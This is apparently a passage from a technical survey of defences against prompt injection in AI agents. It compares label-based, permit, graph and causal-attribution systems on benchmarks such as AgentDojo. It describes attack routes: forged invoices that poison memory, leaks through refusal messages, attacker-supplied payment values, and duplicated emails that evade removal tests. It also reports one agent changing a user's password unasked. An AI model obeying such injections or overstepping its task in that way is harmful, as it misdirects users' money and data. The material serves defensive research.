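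In this system, untrusted text can supply a protected argument only after trusted code has validated the value for that one argument. The call also needs its own permit, which the software uses up before the tool runs. Ana's request could produce a permit for one payment for order 118. Neither the payment for order 119 nor an accidental repeat of call 1 would have a permit. In 400 trial runs of a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro saw no unauthorised argument, effect or call get past the gate, and the agent completed 231 of the tasks safely. Runs that ended because the gate refused a call did not count as completed.

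Untrusted text almost always has some influence on an agent's choice, so a check of the control label alone would refuse nearly every call. The permit avoids this problem by recording that someone with authority asked for the call, whatever else was in the context.

In *ClawMMU*, a design not yet implemented, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) check only the sources of a tool call's arguments. They argue that anything in the context may influence the decision to call a tool, and that no label captures the model's reasoning. They accept that the model may still make the wrong call with properly sourced arguments. For permissions that the owner granted in advance, such as one to pay the rent every month, they use a stricter rule, close to the history rule. If the model had anything untrusted in its context when it proposed the payment, the owner has to approve that particular payment.

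Hu and colleagues are probably right about labels, but a permit can be written without reconstructing the model's reasoning if the request is specific enough. "Pay order 118" is specific enough, but "Deal with whatever the suppliers need" would be too vague even with a record of what influenced the model.

### Text that acts as an instruction

In the Java programs, a returned file name could change which file the program opened, but it couldn't make the program send an email, because no programmer had written code to send one. An agent receives a supplier's text as data, through the same channel as a database entry, but the text can prompt a call to any tool the agent has.

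This weakens the static permissions that all three rules rely on. An administrator can fit an ordinary program's permissions to what the program does. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a language model can act as nearly any program, and that a task may have no developer to write its policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. Ana's assistant has {read, pay, email} because she might ask it for any of these, though many of her requests need only one. Christodorescu and colleagues still consider least privilege necessary, but say it must be combined with defences that separate instructions from data.

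Any part of the context can influence any output, and the context contains more than Ana's request and the results of tool calls. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes how agents such as Codex and Claude Code assemble it from many sources, including files of earlier dialogue, tool descriptions, configuration files, facts about the computer, and skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. Each source has a priority level, and agents like Claude Code can discover and load new skills while they run. A record of influence that covered only web pages and emails would miss all of these sources. This could be serious because a stranger who alters a high-priority file may influence the model more than one who sends an email.

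### Causes that merge and branch

An agent's action can have several causes, and one input can affect several actions, so the causes form a graph, whereas a call stack records only one caller for each frame. For example, an agent may merge ten supplier emails into one summary, and one of those emails may lead to a payment and a note in the agent's memory as well as a sentence in the summary. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an information-flow graph of this kind to monitor interactions between agents and tools. The graph is designed partly for systems of several agents, and the paper demonstrates a variant of the confused deputy problem in such systems.

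Merging can make a record too coarse to be useful. If a summary gets only the permissions common to all its inputs, one email with {read} limits the whole text, including the lines that came from the order database. Where the data has a fixed structure, keeping a separate record for each field reduces the problem. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of a contact record with a trusted name and an email address that an outsider supplied. A check can then refuse to send mail to that address while still letting the agent use the name. This works only if someone decides how far to trust each field, because otherwise every field inherits the label of the whole record. Separate records also don't help with free prose, such as a supplier's email, because it has no fields.

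### Causes that act later

A call stack disappears when the program ends, but many agents keep notes for later sessions. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a forged invoice with instructions to use a certain bank account for all future payments. The agent saves the instructions in a memory summary and pays the attacker weeks later. By then, the forged instructions look like the agent's own notes. A history that restarts each session wouldn't contain the invoice either, so the note's origin has to be stored with the note.

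Parallel work needs a rule for splitting and combining records. In Abadi and Fournet's design, a new thread starts with its parent's current permissions, and when two threads join, the runtime intersects their sets. Suppose Ana's assistant starts one sub-agent to read the emails and another to pay for order 118. The email agent drops to {read}, while the payment agent keeps pay and can make call 1. When both have finished, the assistant is left with {read}. The payment can go through whichever sub-agent finishes first. Splitting the work would become unsafe if the sub-agents exchanged notes through a shared file while running, because neither permission set would reflect the exchange. Abadi and Fournet advise caution with shared memory.

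The assistant can also postpone a call. If a supplier's email leads it to schedule a payment for Friday, a scheduler starts the payment that day, and the stack may show only the scheduler and the payment tool. This resembles the object that deleted a file when the main program started it. As a general remedy, Fournet and Gordon discuss capturing the permissions in force when code creates the task and restoring them when the task runs, as Java and .NET did for new threads. This wouldn't help Ana under the stack rule, because the email reader had already returned when the assistant scheduled the payment, so the captured set would still contain the pay permission.

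### A refusal as a cause

When a check refuses a call, the model usually receives an error message and continues. That message enters its context and may reveal, for instance, that a confidential record exists. The model may then mention this in a later call that looks harmless. Chinaei calls the deliberate use of this effect "causality laundering". The protected record never reaches the agent, so labels on returned data don't show the leak.

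The history rule had a similar weakness long before AI agents. Banerjee and Naumann show in *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow* that the rule's set of current permissions can leak a secret. Suppose a program runs a low-permission component only if some secret condition is true. The permissions stay reduced after the component returns, so later code can learn the secret by testing whether a permission is missing. Ordinary stack inspection doesn't have this leak because it restores the caller's permissions when the component returns.

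Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) treats a refused tool call as a cause of the agent's next call. It sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they return and the fields within that data. When ARM refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph and draws an edge from it to the next call the agent proposes. It then refuses any call that can be reached from an earlier refusal through such an edge. ARM can't observe whether the refusal affected the model's reasoning, so it bases the edge on timing alone.

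After refusing call 2, ARM would also block call 3, Ana's summary, because it is the assistant's next proposal after a refusal. Chinaei acknowledges that the method will stop some harmless calls. It can also miss a leak if the information passes through several steps before it leaves.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-written attack scenarios, each designed to depend on a different feature of the graph. ARM blocked all three, while a baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed them all. ARM's check took less than a millisecond. The test shows that the graph can represent these causes, but it doesn't measure how often ARM wrongly refuses an action, and Chinaei has not yet run the system on a large benchmark with current models. In one scenario, the agent emails a finance department a summary of an untrusted message, and blocking that email counts as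 a success. ARM could hardly distinguish that email from the summary Ana asked for.

### Which record captures which cause

A designer who wants to cover all these causes needs several records, because a stack shows only the code that is still running.

| Cause of the action | Visible on a call stack? | Record that would capture it |
|---|---|---|
| A plug-in that is still running when it requests a payment | Yes | The stack itself |
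| Code that returned before the action | No | A history of the code that ran, or labels on the values it returned |
| An email that supplied an account or amount | No | A source label on each argument |
| An email that prompted the model to make the call | No | A list of everything in the context at the time; a permit can show separately that the user asked for the call |
| Several sources merged into one summary | No | A graph from each output back to its inputs, with separate entries for fields where possible |
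| A note stored in an earlier session | No | A source label stored with the note |
| A sub-agent working in parallel | Only if the runtime passes the parent's security state to the new stack | Permissions or labels copied at the start and combined at the end |
| A task scheduled earlier | Only if the runtime saves the creator's security state | Labels saved with the task, including those of content read before its creation |
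| An earlier refusal | No | An entry for the refused call, with links to later calls |

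## Labelling content by source and checking the labels at each tool call

Of the rules compared so far, only the one that labels values allowed Ana's €1,200 payment and blocked the €4,800 one. When the model's choice counted as a branch, that rule blocked both. Several groups have since built agent systems around such labels, and much of their work is on keeping the labels useful after the agent has fetched untrusted content.

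A label is a mark on a piece of data that records how far the system trusts it or who may see it. The software around the model handles labels in five steps:

1. **Assign.** When a tool returns data, the software attaches a label according to where the data came from.
2. **Combine.** When data from several sources merge, the software computes a label at least as strict as each of theirs.
3. **Label the model's output.** The output gets the combined label of everything the model had in its context.
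4. **Check.** Before a tool call runs, a policy compares the labels of the call and its arguments with what that tool requires.
5. **Label the result.** The result gets a label that combines those of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.

The model has no part in these steps, so nothing written in an email can change the email's label.

### Integrity and confidentiality

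An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data. In its simplest form it has two values, trusted and untrusted, and a combination counts as trusted only if every part does. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Only someone who may read every part may read the combination. For data with integrity *I* and readers *R*, the rule is

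(*I*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*I*₂, *R*₂) = (the less trusted of *I*₁ and *I*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Suppose Ana has a colleague, Ben, who can also open the order database, and that two suppliers, Arden and Birch, wrote to her today.

| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Database entry for order 118 | Trusted | Ana, Ben |
| Arden's email | Untrusted | Ana, Arden |
| Birch's email | Untrusted | Ana, Birch |
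| Summary of both emails | Untrusted | Ana |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written the data. When two pieces of data are combined, the new label is the union of their lists, because anyone on either list may have written part of the result. The permission sets in the earlier examples, {read} for an email and {read, pay} for the order database, are a finer kind of integrity label because they list the operations each source may cause.

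Integrity labels can stop a stranger's text from influencing a payment, and confidentiality labels can stop a summary from reaching someone who shouldn't see it. A confidentiality check alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

### One label for the whole context

The simplest labelled agent keeps a single running label for its whole context. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, proved how this label develops. If it starts with readers *R*₀ and trust level *t*₀, and the agent then takes in *n* items with labels (*Rᵢ*, *tᵢ*), the result is

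(*R*₀ ∩ *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*, the lowest of *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*)

They call this result "collapse" because the entire history reduces to one intersection and one minimum. The label can only become stricter. With |*U*| users and |*T*| trust levels, it can tighten at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times, which is 11 times for ten users and two levels. After that it cannot change, and by then the agent may be unable to do anything consequential.

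Kravchenko and colleagues also proved that if a call fails because the context is too untrusted, or because the recipient isn't among the permitted readers, no further reading can make it pass, even if the new content is trustworthy. Once Arden's email is in the context, the assistant can't pay for order 118, however many times it looks the order up. The history-based rule had the same defect, although it recorded which code had run rather than which data the agent had read.

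Costa and colleagues measured how policy checks affected task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With one label for the whole context and policy checks on, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% without checks. On the Slack tasks, its completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. The rate didn't fall on travel tasks, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing.

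Some systems, such as RTBAS, estimate which parts of the context affected an output and ignore the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues instead kept the strict rule that the labels of everything in the context apply, and reduced what the model reads.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the model's sight

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses a planner, an ordinary program that receives each new message and then queries the model, calls a tool, or gives the user a final answer. The model's output gets the combined label of the conversation and the tool descriptions. This is deliberately pessimistic, because labels can't be tracked precisely through a language model. When the model requests a tool call, FIDES checks the policy before running the call. If the policy forbids it, FIDES tells the model, which can then try something else.

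FIDES compares the label of each field in a tool result with the label of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation's label stricter, the planner stores the field in its own memory and shows the model only a variable name. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call, the planner replaces the name with the stored content and its label.

Ana's request would run as follows:

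1. The model asks to read the emails. Their text is untrusted, so the planner stores it and shows the model the name *emails*.
2. The model looks up order 118. The entry is trusted, so the model sees the account and the amount. (The tests hid data only on the basis of integrity, not confidentiality.)
3. The model proposes call 1. Nothing untrusted has entered the conversation, so the call passes.
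4. The model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise *emails*. The planner stores the answer as *summary* and labels it untrusted.
5. The model proposes call 3, an email to Ana with *summary* as its body.

The model that chooses the calls never proposes call 2, because it hasn't read the email containing the request. The quarantined model has read the email and may well follow its instructions, but it has no tools. Costa and colleagues took this division from Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL, which also fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, uses a similar division.

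Hiding all the content fails when the next step depends on it. When Ana says, "If anyone asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar," the model has to determine whether anyone did. It can read the emails directly, but that makes the conversation untrusted. FIDES also lets it query the quarantined model for a yes or no and see only that answer. The label records the answer's type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted prose.

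A one-bit answer, such as yes or no, can't carry an instruction, but it can still be wrong. In Zhou and Zhang's release workflow, described earlier, a false "yes" was enough to send out confidential data. A yes or no from a supplier's email is probably good enough for creating a calendar entry, but I would not let it trigger a payment.

FIDES also doesn't prevent all leaks. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data can't flow directly into places where an attacker could see it. But someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about that data. Preventing this would mean blocking nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential.

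### A separate rule for each argument

Call 3 shows why a call needs more than one label. The body has to come from untrusted emails, but the recipient must come from Ana. A policy that requires the whole call to be trusted would refuse the summary, and a policy that accepts untrusted content anywhere in the call would let an email choose who receives it. Each argument therefore needs its own rule:

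| Tool and argument | Integrity required | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payment: account and amount | Trusted | Both match the order that Ana named |
| Email: recipient | Trusted | The recipient may read everything in the body |
| Email: body | Any | The body contains no untrusted links |

Call 3 passes because Ana's request supplies the recipient and the summary's set of readers is {Ana}. The check would block the assistant from sending the same summary to Arden, because Arden may not read what Birch wrote. The condition on links comes from the FIDES tests. It prevents a leak in which a web address contains confidential data and someone's software sends that data to the attacker's server by opening the link.

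Hidden variables make these rules more important. In the FIDES tests, the policy for sending money checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. Suppose Ana had asked her assistant to pay the invoice in Arden's latest email. The quarantined model would extract an account number into a variable, and the main model, which had read nothing untrusted, would propose a payment to it. That policy would allow the payment, whoever owned the account, so an attacker wouldn't need to write an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such attacks as malicious data injection, separately from prompt injection, and gives attacker-supplied financial values as an example.

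In Santos-Grueiro's system, a file path that trusted code has approved for one argument can't determine the tool or a deployment target. The software refuses any call that contains an unclassified field. Hu and colleagues use a similar scheme in ClawMMU, where a reviewer marks each argument as either requiring a trusted source or accepting any source, and the software refuses calls with unmarked arguments. Hu and colleagues consider the main remaining risk to be that a reviewer wrongly marks an argument as accepting any source.

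Santos-Grueiro points out that a text field is harmless only if nothing further along acts on it, so even an email body, which seems an obvious candidate for that marking, may not qualify. A comment on a programming site, for example, may contain a command that a bot there will carry out. If another agent reads Ana's mailbox, her summary becomes untrusted input for that agent and needs to keep its label.

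### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues paired each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with every attack task from the same environment, using 36 attack tasks in total. The attacks were injections written by someone who knew which tools the agent had. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted a few successes, but the researchers inspected these by hand and rejected them because either the policy had blocked the tool or the attack had changed only the wording of an answer.

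The checks, rather than the hidden variables, account for the zero. The variables mainly help the agent get work done while the checks are on. The percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking were:

| Model and configuration | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, one context label and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
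| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, one context label and checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

On average across the four environments, FIDES beat the single-label agent by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With o1, the average fell from 84% without protection to 61% with FIDES, a drop users would notice, though Costa and colleagues call the loss compared with unprotected systems modest. Some of the failures were correct refusals, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which FIDES is supposed to refuse. In other failures, the model mixed up variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. The stronger model, o1, made better use of the variables, so newer models may lose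 less, but these results don't show how much less.

Two features of the test make the security result look better than it should. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels were certain to be right for those attacks. The experiment therefore tests whether the labels are enforced, not whether a company would label its own data correctly. AgentDojo's attacks are also dated, and any defence would record no successful attacks on a model that already ignores them. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, obeyed none of them in 160 office-task runs with no defence, whereas GPT-4o had obeyed 31%.

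### Getting out of a refusal

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, keeps the single running label and adds ways to continue after a refusal. Before a call runs, APPA checks what the label would become, which matters for tools that read and send in one step. In their example, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. The agent's label before the call permits sending to outsiders, so checking that label alone would allow the email. APPA adds the ledger's declared label first and refuses the call. When a tool returns, APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the context, in case the declared label was wrong.

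A refusal comes with a list of the routes that the policy leaves open:

- **Meet a missing condition.** If the policy requires the agent to log a contract before emailing it, the agent can log it and try again.
- **Get a ruling for this one call.** A person, a fixed rule or another model approves the exact call. The approval leaves the label unchanged and doesn't extend to later calls.
- **Transform the data.** Trusted code removes the names from a personnel file, for instance, and the cleaned version gets a looser label. Trusted code can also assign a definite label to data from a tool that nobody has labelled yet.
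- **Read in a child branch.** The agent starts a temporary copy of itself, which inherits its label and conversation. The copy reads the untrusted material, and only the copy's label tightens.

Free text from the child branch would expose the parent to untrusted content again. The parent can therefore fix a form in advance that allows only yes or no, bounded numbers, choices from a list and similar values, and APPA rejects anything else. As with FIDES's single bit, an answer can fit the form and still be false, so the people who run the system have to decide whether to treat such answers as trusted.

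With APPA, Ana's assistant could pay for order 118 and have a child branch summarize the emails. The summary couldn't return to the parent as trusted because it is free text. But the branch could send it directly to Ana if the email tool accepted untrusted text in the message body, since she is allowed to read everything in the summary.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on two benchmarks and saw no successful attack in 1,320 runs. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, APPA completed 64% to 77%, while an unprotected agent completed 83% to 98%. Part of that gap comes from three tasks that require an exact phrase, which APPA's restricted answers lacked. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows, APPA completed 87% to 91%, about as many as the same system with its policy open. But the researchers designed Bench-Corp together with APPA, so the AgentThreatBench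 result better indicates what another company might get.

APPA completed far fewer tasks without its recovery routes. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35% when refusals no longer came with a plan for resolving them. No attack succeeded in either case. APPA also did much better than two FIDES configurations on Bench-Corp. This is weak evidence about FIDES as a design, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves, and the policies didn't include Bench-Corp's rules on exact recipients, ordering and outside approval.

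### Rules over a recorded history

A running label discards most of the history of a run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that keeps this history and works out labels from it when needed. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced.

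Before a sensitive action, FORGE turns the graph into a list of facts and applies a policy written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Its main example blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted input influenced it and it carries a secret:

Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*), Tainted(*a*), HasSecret(*a*)

Tainted(*e*) ← UntrustedInput(*e*)

Tainted(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *e′*), Tainted(*e′*)

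The last two lines serve as an integrity label. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and Datalog applies this rule recursively through the whole chain of dependencies. A similar pair of rules tracks secrets. If the policy yields both Deny and Allow for an action, Deny takes precedence. If it yields neither, the operator's chosen default applies.

Rules based on the graph can check things that a label can't express, such as whether a manager approved this request or whether the required tests ran before the agent published its code. Ana's company could refuse a payment if the graph already contains one for the same order, which would catch an accidental repeat of call 1.

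The graph alone is no better than a running label at separating call 1 from call 2. FORGE doesn't model why an agent made a choice, so it counts everything the agent saw before proposing a call as a possible influence. Both payments are therefore tainted. To tell them apart, the company would have to add a rule that compares the account and amount with the order record.

On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE let through about as many attacks as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks. Datalog guarantees that every check on a finite set of facts finishes with a single answer, but whether the answer is right depends on the policy and on how complete the recorded graph is. FORGE can save effort by translating a policy from ordinary language into Datalog, but it would enforce a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one.

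Sometimes nobody knows whether a document is sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also converts an agent's history into Datalog, but gives each starting fact a probability instead of treating it as certain.

### Labels on stored memory

Hu and colleagues' ClawMMU stores a label with every piece of memory to catch cases like the forged invoice described earlier. The label records who produced the memory, which tasks may use it, which sources it came from, and how much authority it has. Tool results and web pages get the lowest level of authority, Evidence, so the model may read them but not act on them.

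A summary gets the lowest authority among its inputs. The model itself counts as a lowest-authority input because injected text can steer what it writes. Anything the model writes to memory therefore keeps the Evidence label until the owner approves it.

ClawMMU can also withdraw trust later. Every source has a counter, and each summary stores the counter values of the sources behind it. If Ana reports the invoice as forged, the invoice's counter goes from 0 to 1. The next time the agent retrieves the summary, ClawMMU finds the old value of 0 and stops relying on the summary's label. It doesn't have to track down every copy, and because the current counters are stored outside the agent's backups, restoring an old backup doesn't restore the trust. ClawMMU is still only a design, so no one has measured how often it would interrupt the owner.

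*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is even stricter, treating a value as trusted only if the user typed it or confirmed it on screen. The system replaces everything else, including tool results, with opaque references that the main model can pass around but not read. A quarantined model without tools searches the stored text. Ana would have to confirm even the bank account in her order database before call 1 could use it.

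They proved two theorems and checked the single-user core of both with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs:

- **Action integrity.** Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either an exact value the user typed or an exact value the user confirmed for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs with the same user input, the same starting state and the same random choices, but different untrusted content. If the confirmation screens and decisions are identical in both, the agent behaves identically in both.

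Under the action theorem, a confirmation applies to a value and a tool, but not to a particular task, time or combination of arguments. Suppose Ana has confirmed a payment of €4,800 to Arden and, on another day, €300 to Birch. All four values now count as confirmed for the payment tool, so a payment of €4,800 to Birch would satisfy the theorem, though Ana never confirmed that combination. Santos-Grueiro's permit would not allow this payment, because it covers one complete action and expires on use.

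Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which malicious text enters the agent's memory and acts in a later session. When a language model made the confirmation decisions, no attack succeeded with any of the four main models, and the agents kept an average of 71% to 93% of the memory abilities tested. But even with a control that confirmed every request, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded. The absence of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that language models make these decisions well, since few attacks were left for them to catch.

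PerMIT also lets users share memories. Once enough users have confirmed an entry, others can use it without confirming it again. Under one set of assumptions about how often reviewers catch malicious entries, Jiang and colleagues calculated that at most 0.9% of attempts to get one approved for sharing would succeed. They didn't test whether real reviewers are that careful, and in their simulations the risk was higher when reviewers' mistakes were correlated.

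### When the labels are wrong

All of these systems enforce their policies using labels that someone else supplied. For example, Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have forwarded it since. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it. The check would then be only as reliable as the detector.

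Content that a trustworthy service stores for other people is especially easy to mislabel. A bank's records are reliable, but whoever sends a payment writes its description and chooses its amount. The FIDES tests treated descriptions as untrusted but amounts as trusted, because no attack in the benchmark targeted the amounts. In one run, the agent changed the user's password because a transaction looked suspiciously large, and the policy allowed it.

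Ana's order database could have the same problem. If suppliers can update their own bank details through a website, the "trusted" account for order 118 is text from a supplier, and an attacker with that supplier's password could redirect call 1 without sending an email. Labelling the whole database by its owner would miss this, so the company would need to label each field by who can write to it and review the labels whenever it changed the website.

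Tools can also do things that the labels don't record. FIDES needs a list of the stored data that each tool may read or change. If a note-taking tool also copies its notes into a shared calendar and the list omits the calendar, untrusted text read back from the calendar can be labelled as trusted. Even a web search may be visible to outsiders, since it can show up in a website's visitor statistics. APPA's second check would catch a result that differs from its declaration, but only after the tool has acted.

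APPA records an effect only when a tool reports success. If a bank makes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, APPA has no record of the payment, so a rule against paying twice allows another. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend either checking with the outside service what happened or giving each request a unique key so that the bank can recognise a repeat.

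## Estimating which content caused a tool call

Software can't track labels precisely through a language model, so a strict system treats everything the model has read as a possible cause of its next call. As a result, it blocks many calls that users want. Some designers instead estimate which content influenced the call. A good estimate would trace call 1 to Ana's request and the order database, and call 2 to the supplier's email, even though all three were in the model's context.

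### Removal tests

One way to test whether part of the model's input caused a tool call is to remove it and see whether the model still proposes the call. MELON, a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues, applies this test to the user's request by running the model a second time with the request masked and comparing the two proposals. If the model still proposes paying €4,800 to account X with Ana's request masked, the instruction probably came from other content it read.

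Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure the effect of each source separately. For a proposed call *Y*, a context *C*, and a source *X* (the user's request or one tool result), the influence of *X* is

Δ(*X*) = ln P(*Y* given *C*) − ln P(*Y* given *C* without *X*)

The following probabilities for call 2 are invented to show the arithmetic:

| What the model has in its context | Probability of call 2 | Influence of the missing source |
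|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | |
| Everything except the supplier's email | 0.01 | ln(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.50 |
| Everything except Ana's request | 0.85 | ln(0.90 / 0.85) = 0.06 |

The email has far more influence on the payment than Ana does, which is the pattern CausalArmor looks for. It works as follows:

1. If the call only reads something, or the context has no untrusted tool results, the call runs.
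2. Otherwise, a scoring model computes the probability of the call with the full context, without the user's request, and without each untrusted result in turn.
3. The software divides each influence by the length of the call, so that one threshold suits both short and long calls.
4. It flags every result whose influence exceeds that of the user's request minus a margin τ. The default is τ = 0, and a higher τ flags more.
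5. Another model removes instructions from the flagged results, and the software blanks out the agent's reasoning since the first of them. The agent then proposes a new call, which runs without a second test.

The blanking in step 5 is necessary because the agent may already have adopted the attacker's plan in its own reasoning. Without it, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

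Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that step 2 needs. Kim and colleagues used a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, which scored all the versions in one batch. The result therefore estimates what influenced the agent from the output of a different model. In their tests, scoring models with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks, while smaller ones missed more.

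CausalArmor can also flag content that the user wanted the agent to use. Call 3 contains a summary of the emails, and a model would almost never write that exact summary without them, so the emails get a high influence score. Ana's request may get a lower one, because a model given the emails and the opening words of the summary can continue it without her request. CausalArmor would then clean the emails and try again. Ana would probably still get a summary, but perhaps without the warning that somebody had asked for €4,800.

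Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the risk. Over *T* steps with *M* possible malicious calls,

P(attack succeeds) ≤ *T* × *M* × e^(−(β + γ))

β measures how strongly the model prefers the user's action without the untrusted text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With ten steps and five malicious calls, β + γ = 10 gives a bound of about 0.2%, while β + γ = 5 gives 34%. The proof assumes that both β and γ are positive, and therefore that the cleaning works. It shows how the risk would fall as cleaning improved, but not whether a particular cleaner is good enough.

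### Replaying the step with cleaned content

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares complete calls instead of probabilities, so it works with commercial models. After each tool result, the software saves the agent's state and has the model propose its next step under up to four conditions, without running any tools during these replays.

| | Tool result as returned | Tool result with suspected instructions removed |
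|---|---|---|
| User's request | Replay 1 | Replay 2 |
| Audit prompt | Replay 3 | Replay 4 |

Under the audit prompt, the model must judge whether the tool result contains instructions meant to direct the agent. If so, the model must quote them and name the action they call for. The software removes only the quoted passages, and replays 2 and 4 use this cleaned version.

AgentSentry raises an alarm if the agent's proposed call disappears between replays 1 and 2 and the action found by the audit disappears between replays 3 and 4. For Ana, replay 1 might propose call 2 and replay 2 might propose call 1. AgentSentry would then keep the cleaned email and continue with call 1. It also raises an alarm if the scores shift towards the untrusted content over three tool results, or if the agent later proposes a consequential call that an earlier audit found.

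Much of AgentSentry's usefulness comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. On AgentDojo's office tasks under attack, an agent using Qwen3-Max completed 92% of tasks when AgentSentry let it continue and 55% when AgentSentry stopped the task at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

### Conflicting results for the same defence

Both groups tested their own system and several competitors on AgentDojo. The table compares the results, in percent, for the same attack template on two models. Without a defense, each model followed about a third of the injections.

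| Tested by | Agent model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor's developers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 32.5 | 32.5 | 53.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON | 0.5 | 13.8 | 49.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, CausalArmor | 0.6 | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| AgentSentry's developers | GPT-4o, none | 33.2 | 36.8 | 78.4 |
| | GPT-4o, MELON | 0.0 | 18.1 | 56.7 |
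| | GPT-4o, CausalArmor | 9.2 | 37.9 | 71.1 |
| | GPT-4o, AgentSentry | 0.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 |

The groups agree that MELON stops almost every attack but leaves the agent unable to finish most of its tasks. They disagree about CausalArmor. Zhang and colleagues report that it intervened in 58% of GPT-4o's harmless tasks, compared with 2% for AgentSentry. Different models, different benchmark versions (629 attack cases against 949) and choices in setting up a competitor's software may explain part of the disagreement. A company considering CausalArmor should run its own test before relying on either set of figures.

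Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on stronger models. With Gemini 3 Pro, it cut the success rate of these injections from 5% to 0.1%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 93% to 87%. On DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker reads the conversation and rewrites database entries to fit it, CausalArmor cut attack success against the same model from 89% to 4%.

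AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max). Each result is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.39% on similar attacks. AgentSentry did worse on 96 longer tasks, in which the injection acted after a delay, passed through stored memory, or came in pieces from several sources. Eleven of these attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 37 against CausalArmor.

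Overhead depends on how often a defense runs its most compute-intensive steps. CausalArmor increased the time for harmless AgentDojo tasks by only 22% to 30%, because it scores only consequential calls and cleans only flagged results. MELON more than doubled that time, as did AgentSentry, which raised it from 17 to 38 seconds with Qwen3-Max and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Two causes that each suffice

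A removal test can miss a cause if something else would have produced the same call. Suppose two emails each tell the assistant to pay €4,800 to account X, and either one is enough to persuade the model. With invented probabilities again:

| What the model has in its context | Probability of call 2 | Influence of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | |
| Everything except the first email | 0.89 | 0.01 |
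| Everything except the second email | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Everything except both emails | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Everything except Ana's request | 0.85 | 0.06 |

If the assistant fetched the emails with separate tool calls, CausalArmor would test them separately. Each email would score lower than Ana's request, so CausalArmor would flag neither and the payment would run. An attacker can easily send the same email twice.

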